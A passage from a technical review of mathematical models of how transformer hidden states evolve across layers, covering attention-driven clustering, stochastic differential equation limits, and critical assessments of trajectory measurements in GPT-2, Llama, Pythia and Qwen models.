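With 10 tokens, ε = 0.01 and α = 0, this bound is about 3,300 at β = 15 and 485,000 at β = 20. In a simulation with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two clusters formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356. They then merged comparatively quickly, because the attraction strengthens as clusters approach each other.

When many tokens are scattered evenly around a circle, they rarely satisfy the condition on the starting positions, but long-lived clusters still appear in simulations. In *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) proved that a very large number of tokens with a nearly uniform start remain close to a family of regular patterns, such as periodic ones, and that β determines which pattern appears. Farid argues that a real network, because its depth is limited, spends its layers in such a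 long transient. If so, the theorem about several clusters is more relevant to language models than the one about eventual collapse.

With other weights, the limiting shape depends on the eigenvalues of V, as Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) show in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) covers models like GPT-2, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. If V is the identity, the tokens again converge to one point, after a long period with several clusters. That point is the first token's position, because the first token attends only to itself and so never moves. The simple weights also make the tokens move in directions that increase an energy function, which rules out cycles. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) shows that without the assumptions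 behind that property, the tokens can keep returning to earlier arrangements instead of settling down.

### Distance, direction and position in the text

Tokens can converge in direction without getting closer in space. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) doesn't confine hidden states to a sphere, so their lengths can change. With two tokens and uniform attention, both tokens have the same velocity, which is the average of their positions. The distance between them stays constant while they move away from the origin, so the angle between them shrinks. If they start 90 degrees apart with equal lengths, the angle is about 40, 15 and 6 degrees at times 1, 2 and 3, the same as on the circle.

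For more general weights, Pham and colleagues give conditions under which all tokens converge to zero and others under which they diverge to infinity. In simulations where the tokens diverge, they form a few groups, each moving in its own direction.

The next version of the model adds positional encoding, which supplies the order of the tokens. Absolute encoding adds a position vector to each token. The model's equation adds this vector at every depth, whereas GPT-2 adds it only once, at the start. A change of variables removes the vector from the equation, so absolute encoding has little effect on the long-run motion. Rotary encoding, which Llama and Mistral use, makes the attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are in the text. This changes the attraction between tokens, and in simulations it could turn a collapse toward zero into divergence. In a trained network without its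 normalization and MLP blocks, the lengths of the hidden states and the distances between them also grew faster with rotary than with absolute encoding.

To see whether collapse hurts a model, Pham and colleagues trained language models with their attention weights constrained to favour either collapse or divergence. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the test perplexity (lower is better) was 33.05 when the weights favoured collapse, 32.37 without constraints and 32.07 when they favoured divergence. The order was the same on a second text dataset. The differences are small, so the collapse regime seems to hurt performance only slightly.

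### Random MLP blocks as shared noise

The models above contain no randomness after the starting positions. Agazzi and colleagues introduce it by restoring the MLP blocks, with random weights like those of an untrained network. For a network with L layers and a total time T, each layer adds T/L times the attention output to a token and rescales the token to length one. It then adds √(T/L) times the MLP output and rescales again. These are the two scalings from the previous section that produce drift and diffusion. As the network becomes deeper and its MLP blocks wider, the tokens approach the SDE

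dx_i = [P_i A(x_i) − ½(d − 1)κx_i] dt + P_i dG(x_i).

Here A(x_i) is the attention output at x_i, which depends on the positions of all the tokens. The noise dG(x) assigns a random vector to every point x on the sphere, with a fresh draw at each moment. The variance of each coordinate of this vector per unit of time is κ. The term with κ is a geometric correction that pulls each token inward, because random steps along straight lines would otherwise gradually carry it off the sphere.

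Agazzi and colleagues match the random draws in the network with those in the SDE and compare the two sets of paths. They take the squared distance between corresponding tokens, average it over the tokens and find its largest value at any depth. The expected value of this error is at most

C((log L)/L + 1/m),

where m is the number of hidden units in each MLP block. The constant C depends on T and the number of tokens, and the bound allows it to grow exponentially with T². Even if C were 1 and the blocks infinitely wide, the bound for a 24-layer network would allow a typical distance of about 0.36 on a sphere of radius 1. With 10,000 layers, it would be about 0.03. The theorem identifies the correct limit, but it doesn't guarantee a good approximation at the depth of GPT-2.

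The noise is common to all tokens because the same MLP block acts on each of them. A draw of its weights creates one field of arrows over the whole sphere, and each token moves along the arrow at its own position. The kicks are not identical unless the tokens coincide. For an MLP that uses ReLU and has no biases, which are constant offsets, the covariance formula in the paper implies a correlation of 0.99 between the kicks to two tokens 10 degrees apart. At 90 degrees the correlation is 0.32, and for opposite tokens it is zero. (These values are for the kicks before the projection onto the sphere.)

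Common noise can bring tokens together even without attraction. When two tokens are close, the difference between their random kicks is roughly proportional to the gap between them, so each layer multiplies the gap by a random factor. As an illustration, suppose this factor is 1.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The factor averages 1, but a layer with 1.4 and a layer with 0.6 together multiply the gap by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. After 100 layers, a typical gap has shrunk to about 0.0002 of its original size.

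Agazzi and colleagues simulated 64 tokens in four dimensions passing through 2,000 MLP layers without attention. With ReLU, tokens that started nearly evenly spread gathered into tight clusters. With tanh and no biases, they gathered at two opposite points, because such an MLP always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs.

In high dimensions, the last stage of this process can be extremely slow. For ReLU without biases, the noise shrinks a small gap between tokens at a rate of 1/(2d), where d is the dimension. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 dimensions, so the noise would take about 2,000 units of time to shrink the gap by a factor of e, while uniform attention would take one. Random biases speed up this stage, partly because an output bias pushes every token in the same direction.

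When attention is also present, the paper proves that a measure of the tokens' spread decays exponentially on average, provided the noise is strong enough relative to any repulsion from attention. This allows attention to be slightly repulsive. For ReLU, the proof requires random biases and more than three dimensions. Under these conditions, the noise also dislodges tokens from balanced arrangements, such as two opposite clusters, that can trap them in the noiseless model.

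Tokens behave differently in the earlier models, which give each token independent noise. Neither Agazzi and colleagues nor Fedorov and colleagues expect the architecture to produce such noise. In the earlier example of two tokens on a circle with uniform attention, suppose each token also receives an independent random rotation with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians over one unit of time. The angle between the tokens then ends up fluctuating around zero, with a standard deviation of about 17 degrees, instead of shrinking to zero. If both tokens receive the same random rotation, it cancels from the difference, and the angle shrinks to 40, 15 and 6 degrees, as it does without noise.

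These results describe a network at initialization, with independent random MLP weights in every layer and one set of attention weights for all layers. Training removes that independence, and GPT-2 has different attention weights in each layer. The form of the noise also depends on its source. When it comes from attention, as in the models of Fedorov, Koubbi and their colleagues, the random change to a token depends on the positions of the other tokens as well as its own.

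### Alignment before and after training

Farid tested the prediction that tokens cluster on the 12-layer version of GPT-2. He scaled the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt to length one, averaged them and used the length of the average as an alignment score. The score is 1 if the hidden states all point the same way and near 0 if their directions cancel. With random weights, the average score over 20 prompts rose from 0.19 to 0.80 across the layers. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

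The untrained network thus behaves as the particle models predict, although the test doesn't separate the effects of attention and the MLP blocks. The trained network's score shows no comparable increase with depth, and its high value doesn't mean that the tokens have merged. The square of the score is the average cosine over all pairs, including each token paired with itself, so a score of 0.81 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.66. Adding the same large vector to every token would also raise the score without changing the distances between them.

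MLP (feed-forward) blocks may explain why the trained model does not collapse further. In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) add these blocks to the particle model as a second force, which depends only on a token's own position. They then compared the direction in which attention alone would turn a hidden state with the direction in which it actually turned, at each layer of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, and two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. One minus the cosine between the two directions, which is zero for perfect agreement, averaged 0.41 in GPT-2 and 0.63 in Llama 3 8B. Attention alone therefore predicts the motion poorly in these models. The actual turn is by definition the combined effect of attention and the MLP, so the comparison shows how much the MLP contributes but doesn't test the equation.

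In a second experiment, Mudarisov and colleagues changed the models by splitting each MLP output into parts parallel and perpendicular to the hidden state and keeping only one. The parallel part changes only the hidden state's length, unless it is large enough to reverse the vector, while the perpendicular part turns it. Keeping only the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.07 to 1.72, depending on the model. Keeping only the parallel part raised it by 7.19 to 12.96, almost as much as removing the MLP output. An increase of 1.72 is large, so length matters in some models, but turning the hidden state clearly matters more.

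They also measured the spread of the directions before and after each block, using one minus the square of Farid's alignment score. Attention often reduced the spread, and the MLP block often increased it again. The random MLP blocks studied by Agazzi and colleagues instead draw tokens together, so training seems to reverse the effect of MLP blocks on clustering, at least in many layers. A rough balance between attention and the MLP blocks would explain the nearly constant alignment in trained GPT-2, though neither study tested this directly.

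## How smooth and how linear is the path measured in trained models?

Alignment scores describe many tokens at one layer. To judge whether a drift term could describe the motion, researchers follow a single hidden state through the layers and measure how far it moves and how sharply it turns. Three idealized paths in a space with thousands of coordinates are useful baselines for these measurements.

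| Path | Cosine between successive steps | Cosine between successive states |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve in many short steps | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Random walk, after l steps of equal length | about 0 | about √(l/(l+1)) |
| Independent random points around the origin | about −0.5 | about 0 |

The random walk gets smoother with depth in the sense that each step turns the state less than the one before. In a high-dimensional space the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so after l steps of length one the state has a length of about √l, and each new step is smaller relative to the state. The cosine between successive states is 0.71 after one step, 0.95 after ten and 0.98 after thirty.

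### Longer steps, smaller turns

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's activations for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. They read the residual stream twice per layer, before the attention block and before the MLP block, which gives 64 points on each path.

Most coordinates of the hidden state start small, grow with depth and tend to keep their sign. The steps between layers stay roughly the same length early on, then lengthen slightly, most steeply in the last third of the network. The cosine between successive states also increases with depth, so the state turns less at each layer. It can turn less even as the steps lengthen because the state itself grows too. Attention blocks change the state less than MLP blocks do.

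For each coordinate, Fernando and Guitchounts also computed the correlation across passages between its values at successive points. The correlations exceed 0.8 from the earliest layers and rise from there. They regard this as unexpected continuity, but a random walk has the same property. If a coordinate is the sum of l independent steps of equal size, its correlation with its next value is √(l/(l+1)), which is 0.82 after two steps and 0.99 after 63. High and rising correlations therefore follow from the residual connection, whether or not the path is smooth.

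Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change from point to point. The coordinates circle in this plot an average of 10.74 times over the 64 points, but the average is close to zero when the order of the layers is shuffled. They interpret the circling as unstable periodic orbits. However, any fluctuating quantity circles in such a plot, because its value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when that rate is negative.

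For a random walk with normally distributed steps, the direction of motion in the plot rotates by an average of √2/8 of a full turn from one step to the next, if the rate of change at a point is calculated as half the difference between its two neighbours. The 64 points give 62 rotations, or about 11 turns in total. Real steps are neither independent nor equal in size, so the close agreement with 10.74 may be partly luck. Still, the count is not evidence of periodic orbits, and shuffling the layers can't rule out a random walk because shuffling would also destroy a random walk's structure.

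### The angle between one step and the next

The cosine between successive steps is a better test, because it distinguishes a smooth curve from a random walk at any depth. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that successive steps in Pythia were at large angles to each other and only weakly correlated. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) reports much smaller angles in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 150 short prompts in five groups. Depending on the model, the average angle was 41 to 48 degrees for prompts that call for several steps of reasoning and 15 to 18 degrees for small variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat".

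Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each group measured. Pandey and colleagues mostly averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt, and averaging reduces movement specific to one token. In the earlier example, where each step had a shared part of length 0.3 and an independent part of length 1, one token's successive steps were about 85 degrees apart. The angle falls to about 62 degrees for the average of ten such tokens, even though no single token moves more smoothly.

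Pandey and colleagues suggest that the angle reflects how much computation a task needs. The difference between the groups of prompts nearly disappears in untrained networks, so it depends on the trained weights. But a reasoning problem and a phrase like "a cat" differ in length and content as well as difficulty, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

Their results on ambiguous words are relevant to the earlier "bank" example. The distance between the vectors for a word in two contexts starts to grow about a fifth of the way through each network and keeps growing up to the last layer. We would expect this if context pushes a token persistently in one direction, and it would be hard to explain with an SDE that draws a fresh kick at every layer. The reported numbers are inconsistent, though. The paper gives a 5.6-fold increase for GPT-2, but the two distances it quotes, 0.11 and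 0.67, differ by a factor of 6.1. The caption of the corresponding figure gives 6.5 and attributes it to "mock data". Until someone repeats the measurements, they are weak evidence for or against a smooth path.

### A zigzag across tokens

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, measured the average cosine between successive steps in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B on problems in law, science, mathematics and programming. It was between −0.40 and −0.42 for each model in every subject. He concludes that the models' reasoning oscillates, and suggests that attention and MLP blocks may push the hidden state in opposite directions.

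Anderson measured the path in generation time, recording the final-layer hidden state at each token as each model wrote up to 512 tokens. Attention and MLP blocks alternate in layer time, but a path with one point per token contains only the result of each complete pass through the layers. The figure therefore can't show how the blocks act on each other, and it isn't evidence about whether the path across layers is smooth.

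It doesn't show oscillation across tokens either. If a, b and c are independent random points with variance s² in every coordinate, the steps b − a and c − b have covariance −s², because both contain b with opposite signs. Each step has variance 2s², so their correlation is −0.5. Adding the same vector to all three points, such as one that represents the topic of the text, doesn't change this correlation because the vector cancels in the differences.

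Anderson correctly treats zero as the value for a random walk, but he doesn't compare his result with independent points. If the correlation between states is r for neighbouring tokens, r² for tokens two apart, r³ for tokens three apart and so on, the expected cosine is −(1 − r)/2, which is −0.4 when r is 0.2. Final-layer states that vary around a common centre, each only slightly similar to the one before, would therefore produce the whole effect. This is plausible because the final layer prepares the prediction of the next token, and a model may need to predict a noun, then a comma, then a verb. Shuffling the tokens of each path and recomputing the cosine would show how much of the −0.4 depends on their order.

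### How much does a linear map explain?

If a layer's update were a linear function of the hidden state, the drift would be a matrix, and much of the mathematics would become easy. Several papers report that the updates in trained models are nearly linear. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) tested seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, four from the Qwen2.5 family and three from Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Koopman theory describes a nonlinear system through a linear rule for functions of its state. The paper's version finds the single matrix A that best predicts x(l+1) as Ax(l) across all layers and all prompts on a topic.

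The prompts came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each subject had 100 prompts and a separate matrix. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the matrices explained about 99 percent of the next state in most interior layers. The median over layers was between 98.7 and 99.8 percent in all seven models.

These percentages refer to the whole next state, most of which was already there before the layer acted. Suppose a step is perpendicular to the hidden state and a tenth of its length. If the hidden state has length 1, the squared length of the next state is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. A map that predicts no change misses only the 0.01, so it explains 1/1.01, or 99 percent, of the next state. In a random walk after 30 steps, predicting no change explains 97 percent.

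Kayal and Dashti did make this comparison, for five of the subjects in Qwen2.5-3B. The average error, relative to the length of the next state, was 0.190 for the fitted matrix and 0.245 for predicting no change, so the matrix's error was only 22 percent lower. If the ratio of the errors were the same at every layer, the matrix would explain about 40 percent of the squared length of the steps, since (0.190/0.245)² is about 0.60. This is far below 99 percent. Kayal and Dashti don't give the no-change error for each layer, so the share for the interior layers could be higher or lower.

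The part of the steps that the matrices explain may be simple growth in length. If every hidden state grew by 10 percent at each layer without turning, 1.1 times the identity matrix would predict the next state perfectly, while predicting no change would give an error of 0.09. Hidden states do grow in length with depth, so a matrix can improve on predicting no change without predicting which way a particular state will turn. There is also no reported test on prompts left out of the fit. Each matrix has rank 100 (it uses 100 directions) and was fitted to only 100 prompts, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

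Kayal and Dashti checked whether a nonlinear rule would do better by trying a kernel method, which first maps each state into a much larger space. Its best error was 0.64. They take this as support for the linear description, but the error is more than twice that of predicting no change, so we can't use the result to judge how nonlinear the layers are.

Kayal and Dashti also cite *Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev et al., 2024), which found a similarity of about 0.99 between the hidden states of adjacent layers after the best linear alignment. This score also compares whole states, so it needs the same caution. A test relevant to a differential equation would measure how much of each step a linear rule predicts on new texts.

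### How many directions do the paths use?

A low-dimensional path would make an equation much easier to fit, since the diffusion matrix for 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million independent entries. Researchers often estimate the effective dimension with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance lies along them. They count how many of these directions it takes to account for, say, 95 percent of the variance.

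The count is sensitive to the number of samples. Anderson applied it to the final-layer state at the end of each prompt. He found 92 to 115 directions for programming, where he had 164 prompts, and 235 to 237 for science, where he had 500. A set of 164 points can't vary in more than 163 directions. For mathematics in both models and law in the smaller one, the count was exactly 501. This looks like a limit of 500 in the calculation, in which case the true values are unknown. Anderson's main result, that legal reasoning contracts from 501 to 274 directions in the larger model, relies on one of these values.

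Kayal and Dashti ranked the directions in which their matrices act by importance and used them to compare subjects. When they used only the most important direction in Qwen2.5-3B, 44 percent of subjects had a nearest neighbour from the same broad category, such as the humanities. With 30 to 50 directions, 72 percent did, compared with 24 percent expected by chance. They acknowledge that a topic's mean hidden state might separate the subjects just as well. Still, the result suggests that a two-dimensional picture of the layers leaves out much of what distinguishes one text from another. It also means that a fitted drift depends on the topic of the texts used to fit it.

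### How layers stretch small differences

We can also measure how a layer changes the difference between two very close hidden states. The layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its output coordinates with respect to its input coordinates. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input gives the change in the output. The Jacobian's largest singular value, σ, is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a small change in the input.

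For L layers with Jacobians J₁ to J_L, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

Λ = (1/L) log σ(J_L ⋯ J₂J₁).

The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate per layer of the small change that the whole network stretches most. "Finite-time" distinguishes it from the ordinary Lyapunov exponent, which physicists define for infinitely long motion and use to identify chaos.

Farid measured both quantities in Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers) at several stages of training. He used eight prompts of 16 tokens and treated the hidden states of all 16 tokens as one large state. For single layers, he took log σ and subtracted the growth in the length of the state. Averaged over layers, the result rose during training from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. A typical layer in the trained models therefore stretches its most sensitive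 direction by a factor of about nine or ten relative to the state.

The network as a whole stretches much less than it would if these per-layer stretches fully compounded. In Pythia-160M, Λ rose only from 0.45 to 0.58, and the higher value corresponds to a total factor of about 1,000 over 12 layers. If each layer's most stretched output direction had lined up with the direction the next layer stretches most, the factor would have been in the tens of trillions. For example, if one two-dimensional layer multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 10 and divides the vertical one by 10, and the next does the opposite, each has σ = 10, but together they leave every point where it was.

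Farid measures how well the stretched directions line up by dividing log σ for the whole network by the sum of log σ over its layers. The ratio is 1 when they line up perfectly. During training, the smaller model's ratio dropped by nearly half, from 0.67 to 0.36. The larger model's ratio started at 0.52 and ended at 0.22.

Both results are evidence against a smooth flow. If each layer were a short Euler step of such a flow, it would change small differences only slightly, so σ should be close to 1, and neighbouring layers should stretch similar directions. The earlier guarantee of a continuous motion also does not apply, because it requires the updates of two points to differ by less than the distance between the points. In a layer that stretches a small difference tenfold, the updates differ by at least nine times that distance. A continuous motion could still exist, but it would have to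 bend sharply within a single layer. Farid's models are very small, however, and σ measures only the most sensitive direction, so a typical small change may grow much less.

Other experiments suggest that layers pull hidden states together. Fernando and Guitchounts moved the hidden state of one prompt in Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, then ran the remaining layers from each point. They describe the result as a self-correcting path with attractor-like behavior in the lower layers. This is compatible with Farid's result, because a layer can pull states together in one plane and stretch them in another direction. But moving a state to a grid point discards everything it contained outside the plane, so the experiment tests large, unnatural changes rather than small ones.

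Pandey and colleagues also use prompts about animals, vehicles and emotions to infer attractors. In the later layers, the average distance between categories increasingly exceeds the average distance within them. This difference would also grow if the categories moved apart while the prompts within each one stayed the same distance from each other, so it doesn't show that related prompts converge.

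### Breaks at the ends and very large coordinates

The first and last layers are the clearest exceptions to a uniform law of motion. In Qwen2.5-3B, Kayal and Dashti's matrices explain almost all of the next state in the middle layers. At the first layer, however, the score is −4 percent, slightly worse than predicting a vector of zeros. It is 35 percent at the second layer, 48 percent at the third and 73 percent at the last. These four layers account for nearly half of the average error over all 36. The other models show similar breaks, and Liu and colleagues likewise found turns of almost 90 degrees at both ends of Pythia-410M. The equation that Sarfati and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 also breaks down at the last layer.

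The break at the end may come partly from how researchers record the states. Pandey and colleagues used the standard output of the Hugging Face library, which returns the last hidden state after the model's final normalization, so the last recorded step includes a rescaling that no earlier step has. That rescaling can't explain the break at the beginning, where the first layers add context to bare token embeddings.

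Pandey and colleagues divide the path into three phases. In GPT-2 Small, the cosine between successive states is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. With random weights, it stays above 0.92 throughout. They report the same phases in all three models, but they set the boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in each model, so the phases would begin and end at the same relative depths whatever the measurements were.

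Stronger evidence for distinct stages comes from experiments that change the network. Farid cites work by Lad and co-authors (2024) in which deleting or swapping middle layers did much less damage than changing the first or last ones. The middle layers would tolerate these changes if the path were a smooth flow, because neighbouring layers would make small and similar changes. But they would be just as tolerant if they averaged many independent estimates of the same update, since the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The experiments therefore support treating the first and last layers separately, but are consistent with both explanations of the middle.

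Farid cites Sun and co-authors (2024), who found that a few activation coordinates, called massive activations, are orders of magnitude larger than the others and nearly independent of the input. Farid suggests that, together with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they mean, they may act as something close to a fixed point, a state that the layers leave almost unchanged. If the first token of a document carries massive activations, this would also explain why Liu and colleagues found that first tokens hardly change direction in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, because ordinary updates can barely turn a vector when a few coordinates make up most of its length.

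Such coordinates can distort every measure that uses the length of the whole state. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate of size 100 and 1,000 coordinates of size 1. Its squared length is 11,000, of which the large coordinate contributes 10,000. A model that predicts this coordinate correctly and sets all the others to zero accounts for 91 percent of the squared length, but loses all the information that distinguishes one text from another. Kayal and Dashti don't state which token's hidden states they used, so it is unclear how much massive activations contribute to their scores. Fitting a drift and a diffusion matrix by minimizing squared error will also favour the few largest coordinates unless they are rescaled first.

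## How is a stochastic equation fitted to layer-by-layer activations?

To fit a stochastic equation to measured paths, researchers need a collection of texts, a rule for the drift and a description of whatever the drift misses. For the medium-sized GPT-2, Sarfati and colleagues obtained an SDE with a linear drift and noise of equal strength in every direction.

### One cloud per layer

The data come from between 3,000 and 14,000 chunks of Thoreau's *Walden*, each 50 tokens long. A chunk can start or stop in the middle of a sentence or even a word. GPT-2 processed each chunk separately, and the hidden state of the chunk's last token was recorded after each of the 24 layers, without the model's final normalization. Each chunk gives a path of 24 points in 1,024 dimensions, and each layer has a cloud with one point per chunk. Every recorded token is at position 50, so the fit can't show how the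 motion depends on position.

They described each cloud with a singular value decomposition. If the N states at one layer are the columns of a matrix X, the decomposition is

X = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular axes of the cloud, ordered from widest to narrowest. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, and s_i/√N is the typical size (root mean square) of the chunks' coordinates along axis i. Row i of Vᵀ lists those coordinates, rescaled so that their squares add up to one. U and S therefore describe the shape of the cloud, and V gives each chunk's position in it.

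These widths are distances from the origin because Sarfati and colleagues did not subtract the mean state first. All the points at a given layer have similar coordinates along the first axis, so this axis mostly captures the average state. The paths of different chunks stay close to a common path, and along some axes the shared movement is large compared with the differences between chunks.

To find out how many axes matter, they kept only the part of the hidden state along the K axes where each layer's cloud is widest, and passed that part on to the next layer. They compared the model's final word probabilities with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. With K = 256, the divergence was about 10 percent of its value for unrelated texts.

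Keeping 256 dimensions at each layer, a quarter of the total, preserves most of the model's output distribution. This is better evidence than a count of the directions that hold most of the variance, because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. The important directions change with depth, so the same 256 would not work at every layer. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the paths lie near a curved surface of about 256 dimensions within the full space.

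### Rotating and stretching the cloud

The drift comes from comparing the clouds at two layers. Let t be the starting layer, t + τ a layer τ steps later, and X' = U'S'V'ᵀ the decomposition at the later layer. The predicted position of a state x is

x̃ = U' S' S⁻¹ Uᵀ x.

From right to left, Uᵀ gives the coordinates of x along the old axes, S'S⁻¹ multiplies coordinate i by s'_i/s_i, and U' places the results along the new axes.

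Suppose a two-dimensional cloud has widths of 4 along a horizontal axis and 1 along a vertical one. At the next layer, the axes have turned by 30 degrees and the widths are 6 and 1. For a state at (2, 1), the coordinate along the long axis becomes 2 × 6/4 = 3, and the other stays at 1. The predicted state is (3, 1) along the turned axes, or about (2.1, 2.4) in the original coordinates.

The rule treats the cloud as an elastic solid in which every point keeps its neighbours. Real hidden states change places within the cloud, so they miss their predicted positions. Sarfati and colleagues computed the residual x' − x̃ for every chunk and every pair of layers in GPT-2. The residuals had a mean near zero and, except in early layers, a nearly normal distribution. Their variance grew exponentially with the end layer and hardly depended on the starting layer. They summarized this by treating each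 coordinate of the residual as an independent normal variable with variance

a exp(λ(t + τ)).

In GPT-2, λ is about 0.18, so the variance grows by about 20 percent per layer and doubles roughly every four layers. The formula is meant as a minimal description and ignores some variation across layers and dimensions.

The reported values of a are 0.64 for GPT-2 and −5.4 for Llama 2 7B. A variance can't be negative, so the second number is probably the natural logarithm of a, which would make a about 0.0045 in Llama 2. If the GPT-2 value is also a logarithm, a is about 1.9 in GPT-2. This uncertainty affects the absolute size of the noise but not its growth rate.

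### From a jump between layers to an SDE

So far the model only describes jumps between whole layers. To get a continuous equation, Sarfati and colleagues let U and S vary smoothly between layers and took τ to be very small. Write U̇ and ṡ_i for the rates of change of U and s_i. Over a short time, U changes by τU̇ and each stretching factor is about 1 + τṡ_i/s_i. If we multiply out the rule and drop terms in τ², the predicted position becomes x + τA(t)x, with

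A(t) = U̇Uᵀ + U diag(ṡ_i/s_i) Uᵀ.

The first term rotates the cloud of activations, and the second stretches it along its axes. The drift is therefore A(t)x, where x is the state and A(t) is a matrix that differs at each depth.

For the noise, they expanded the fitted variance in the same way:

a exp(λ(t + τ)) ≈ a exp(λt) + aλ exp(λt) τ.

Only the second term grows with τ, and they used it as the variance of the random kick. The Langevin equation is then

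dx = A(t)x dt + √(aλ exp(λt)) dW.

The corresponding Fokker-Planck equation for the density p of the whole cloud is

∂p/∂t = −∇·(A(t)x p) + ½aλ exp(λt) ∇²p.

Here the noise spreads the cloud by the same amount in every direction.

The equation's noise has two parameters, but its drift depends on the axes and singular values of each layer's cloud. In 1,024 dimensions, these amount to 524,800 independent numbers per layer, or about 12.6 million for 24 layers. The total is around 3.5 percent of GPT-2 Medium's 355 million parameters. The equation is therefore much smaller than the network, but Sarfati and colleagues' description of it as having few parameters is true only of the noise.

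The continuous paths also depend on how the axes U and the singular values S change between layers, where there are no measurements. Sarfati and colleagues interpolated the singular values with polynomials and gradually rotated each set of axes into the next. They note that different interpolations give different solutions and that the positions between layers have no interpretive value. The real paths are deterministic, and the noise mainly represents context that the equation omits.

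### Simulations, random text and random weights

Solving the Fokker-Planck equation numerically in 1,024 dimensions takes too much computation, so Sarfati and colleagues simulated individual paths from the Langevin equation. They ran ten paths from each real state at layer 12 to layer 16 and plotted the results along the four axes with the widest spread. The simulated and real point clouds looked similar.

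They also tested the rotate-and-stretch rule without its noise term. They trained a linear classifier, which separates two sets of points with a flat boundary, to tell the real states from the predicted ones. Training used 70 percent of the points and testing used the rest, with starting layers from 12 to 18 and end layers from 13 to 21. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was 46 to 49 percent for predictions one layer ahead and at most 61 percent for longer ones.

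Sarfati and colleagues also gave GPT-2 sequences of random tokens to see whether the pattern was specific to language. The activations followed a similar path to those for real text, but a linear classifier could tell the two apart at every layer. They conclude that activations for language and random text move on separate, neighbouring surfaces. But the comparison doesn't show that the difference comes from meaning or grammar. A token drawn evenly from the vocabulary is usually much rarer than the last token of a passage from *Walden*, so the identity of the last token may be enough to separate the two groups. Shuffling the tokens of *Walden* before cutting it into chunks would remove this difference in frequency.

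When all of GPT-2's weights were reset to random values, the paths were straight and almost parallel. The residual variance no longer followed the exponential rule, and the residuals had many more extreme values than a normal distribution has. The pattern measured in the trained model therefore doesn't follow from the architecture alone.

In a third test, they kept the first 12 layers and reset the other 12. The paths moved as before up to layer 12, then only spread out a little around the point they had reached. Scale may partly explain this. GPT-2 normalizes the hidden state before each block, so the size of a random block's output doesn't grow with the length of the state. An update that noticeably moves a short hidden state in an untrained network can be negligible for one that 12 trained layers have lengthened.

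### Larger models and the last layer

The same procedure gave a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, with λ at about 0.27. The residual variance grows about 4,300-fold between the first and last layers, compared with about 63-fold in GPT-2. The published noise statistics for Llama 2 come from only 1,000 chunks, so the fit gives no stretching factor for at least 3,096 of the 4,096 directions. A new text's hidden state could lie partly in those directions.

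Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B also fit the pattern, except at the last layer. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the rule works up to layer 31 and then gives a much larger error than expected. In Llama 3.2 1B, both the mean and variance of the residuals depart from the pattern at the last of its 16 layers. Sarfati and colleagues report no such departure in GPT-2 or Llama 2. All the models also show smaller deviations in the first few layers.

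They suggest that fine-tuning may have changed the first and last layers more than the rest. Another possible cause is the recording problem that affects Pandey and colleagues' data. The Hugging Face code for Llama models also applies the final normalization before recording the last state, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) confirms. If Sarfati and colleagues used this output for the newer models, their last step rescales each state by an amount that depends on its length, which a single matrix can't reproduce.

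Llama 2 weakens this explanation, because it uses the same type of code but shows no reported break. The final normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and these factors may fit the trend in Llama 2 but not in the newer models. Recording the states before the final normalization would show whether it causes the break.

The last layer may also function differently from the others. Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers turn hidden states sharply and also change their length much more than the middle layers do. *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, by Liu, Sarfati and colleagues, has since extended the method to other models. Its abstract describes distinct learning stages but gives no measurements of the last layer.

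### Why similar clouds are weak evidence

The classifier test's success is less informative than it seems. The argument for this is not in Sarfati and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their formulas by simple algebra.

If we apply the rotate-and-stretch rule to all the states at once, the predicted cloud is

X̃ = U'S'S⁻¹Uᵀ(USVᵀ) = U'S'Vᵀ.

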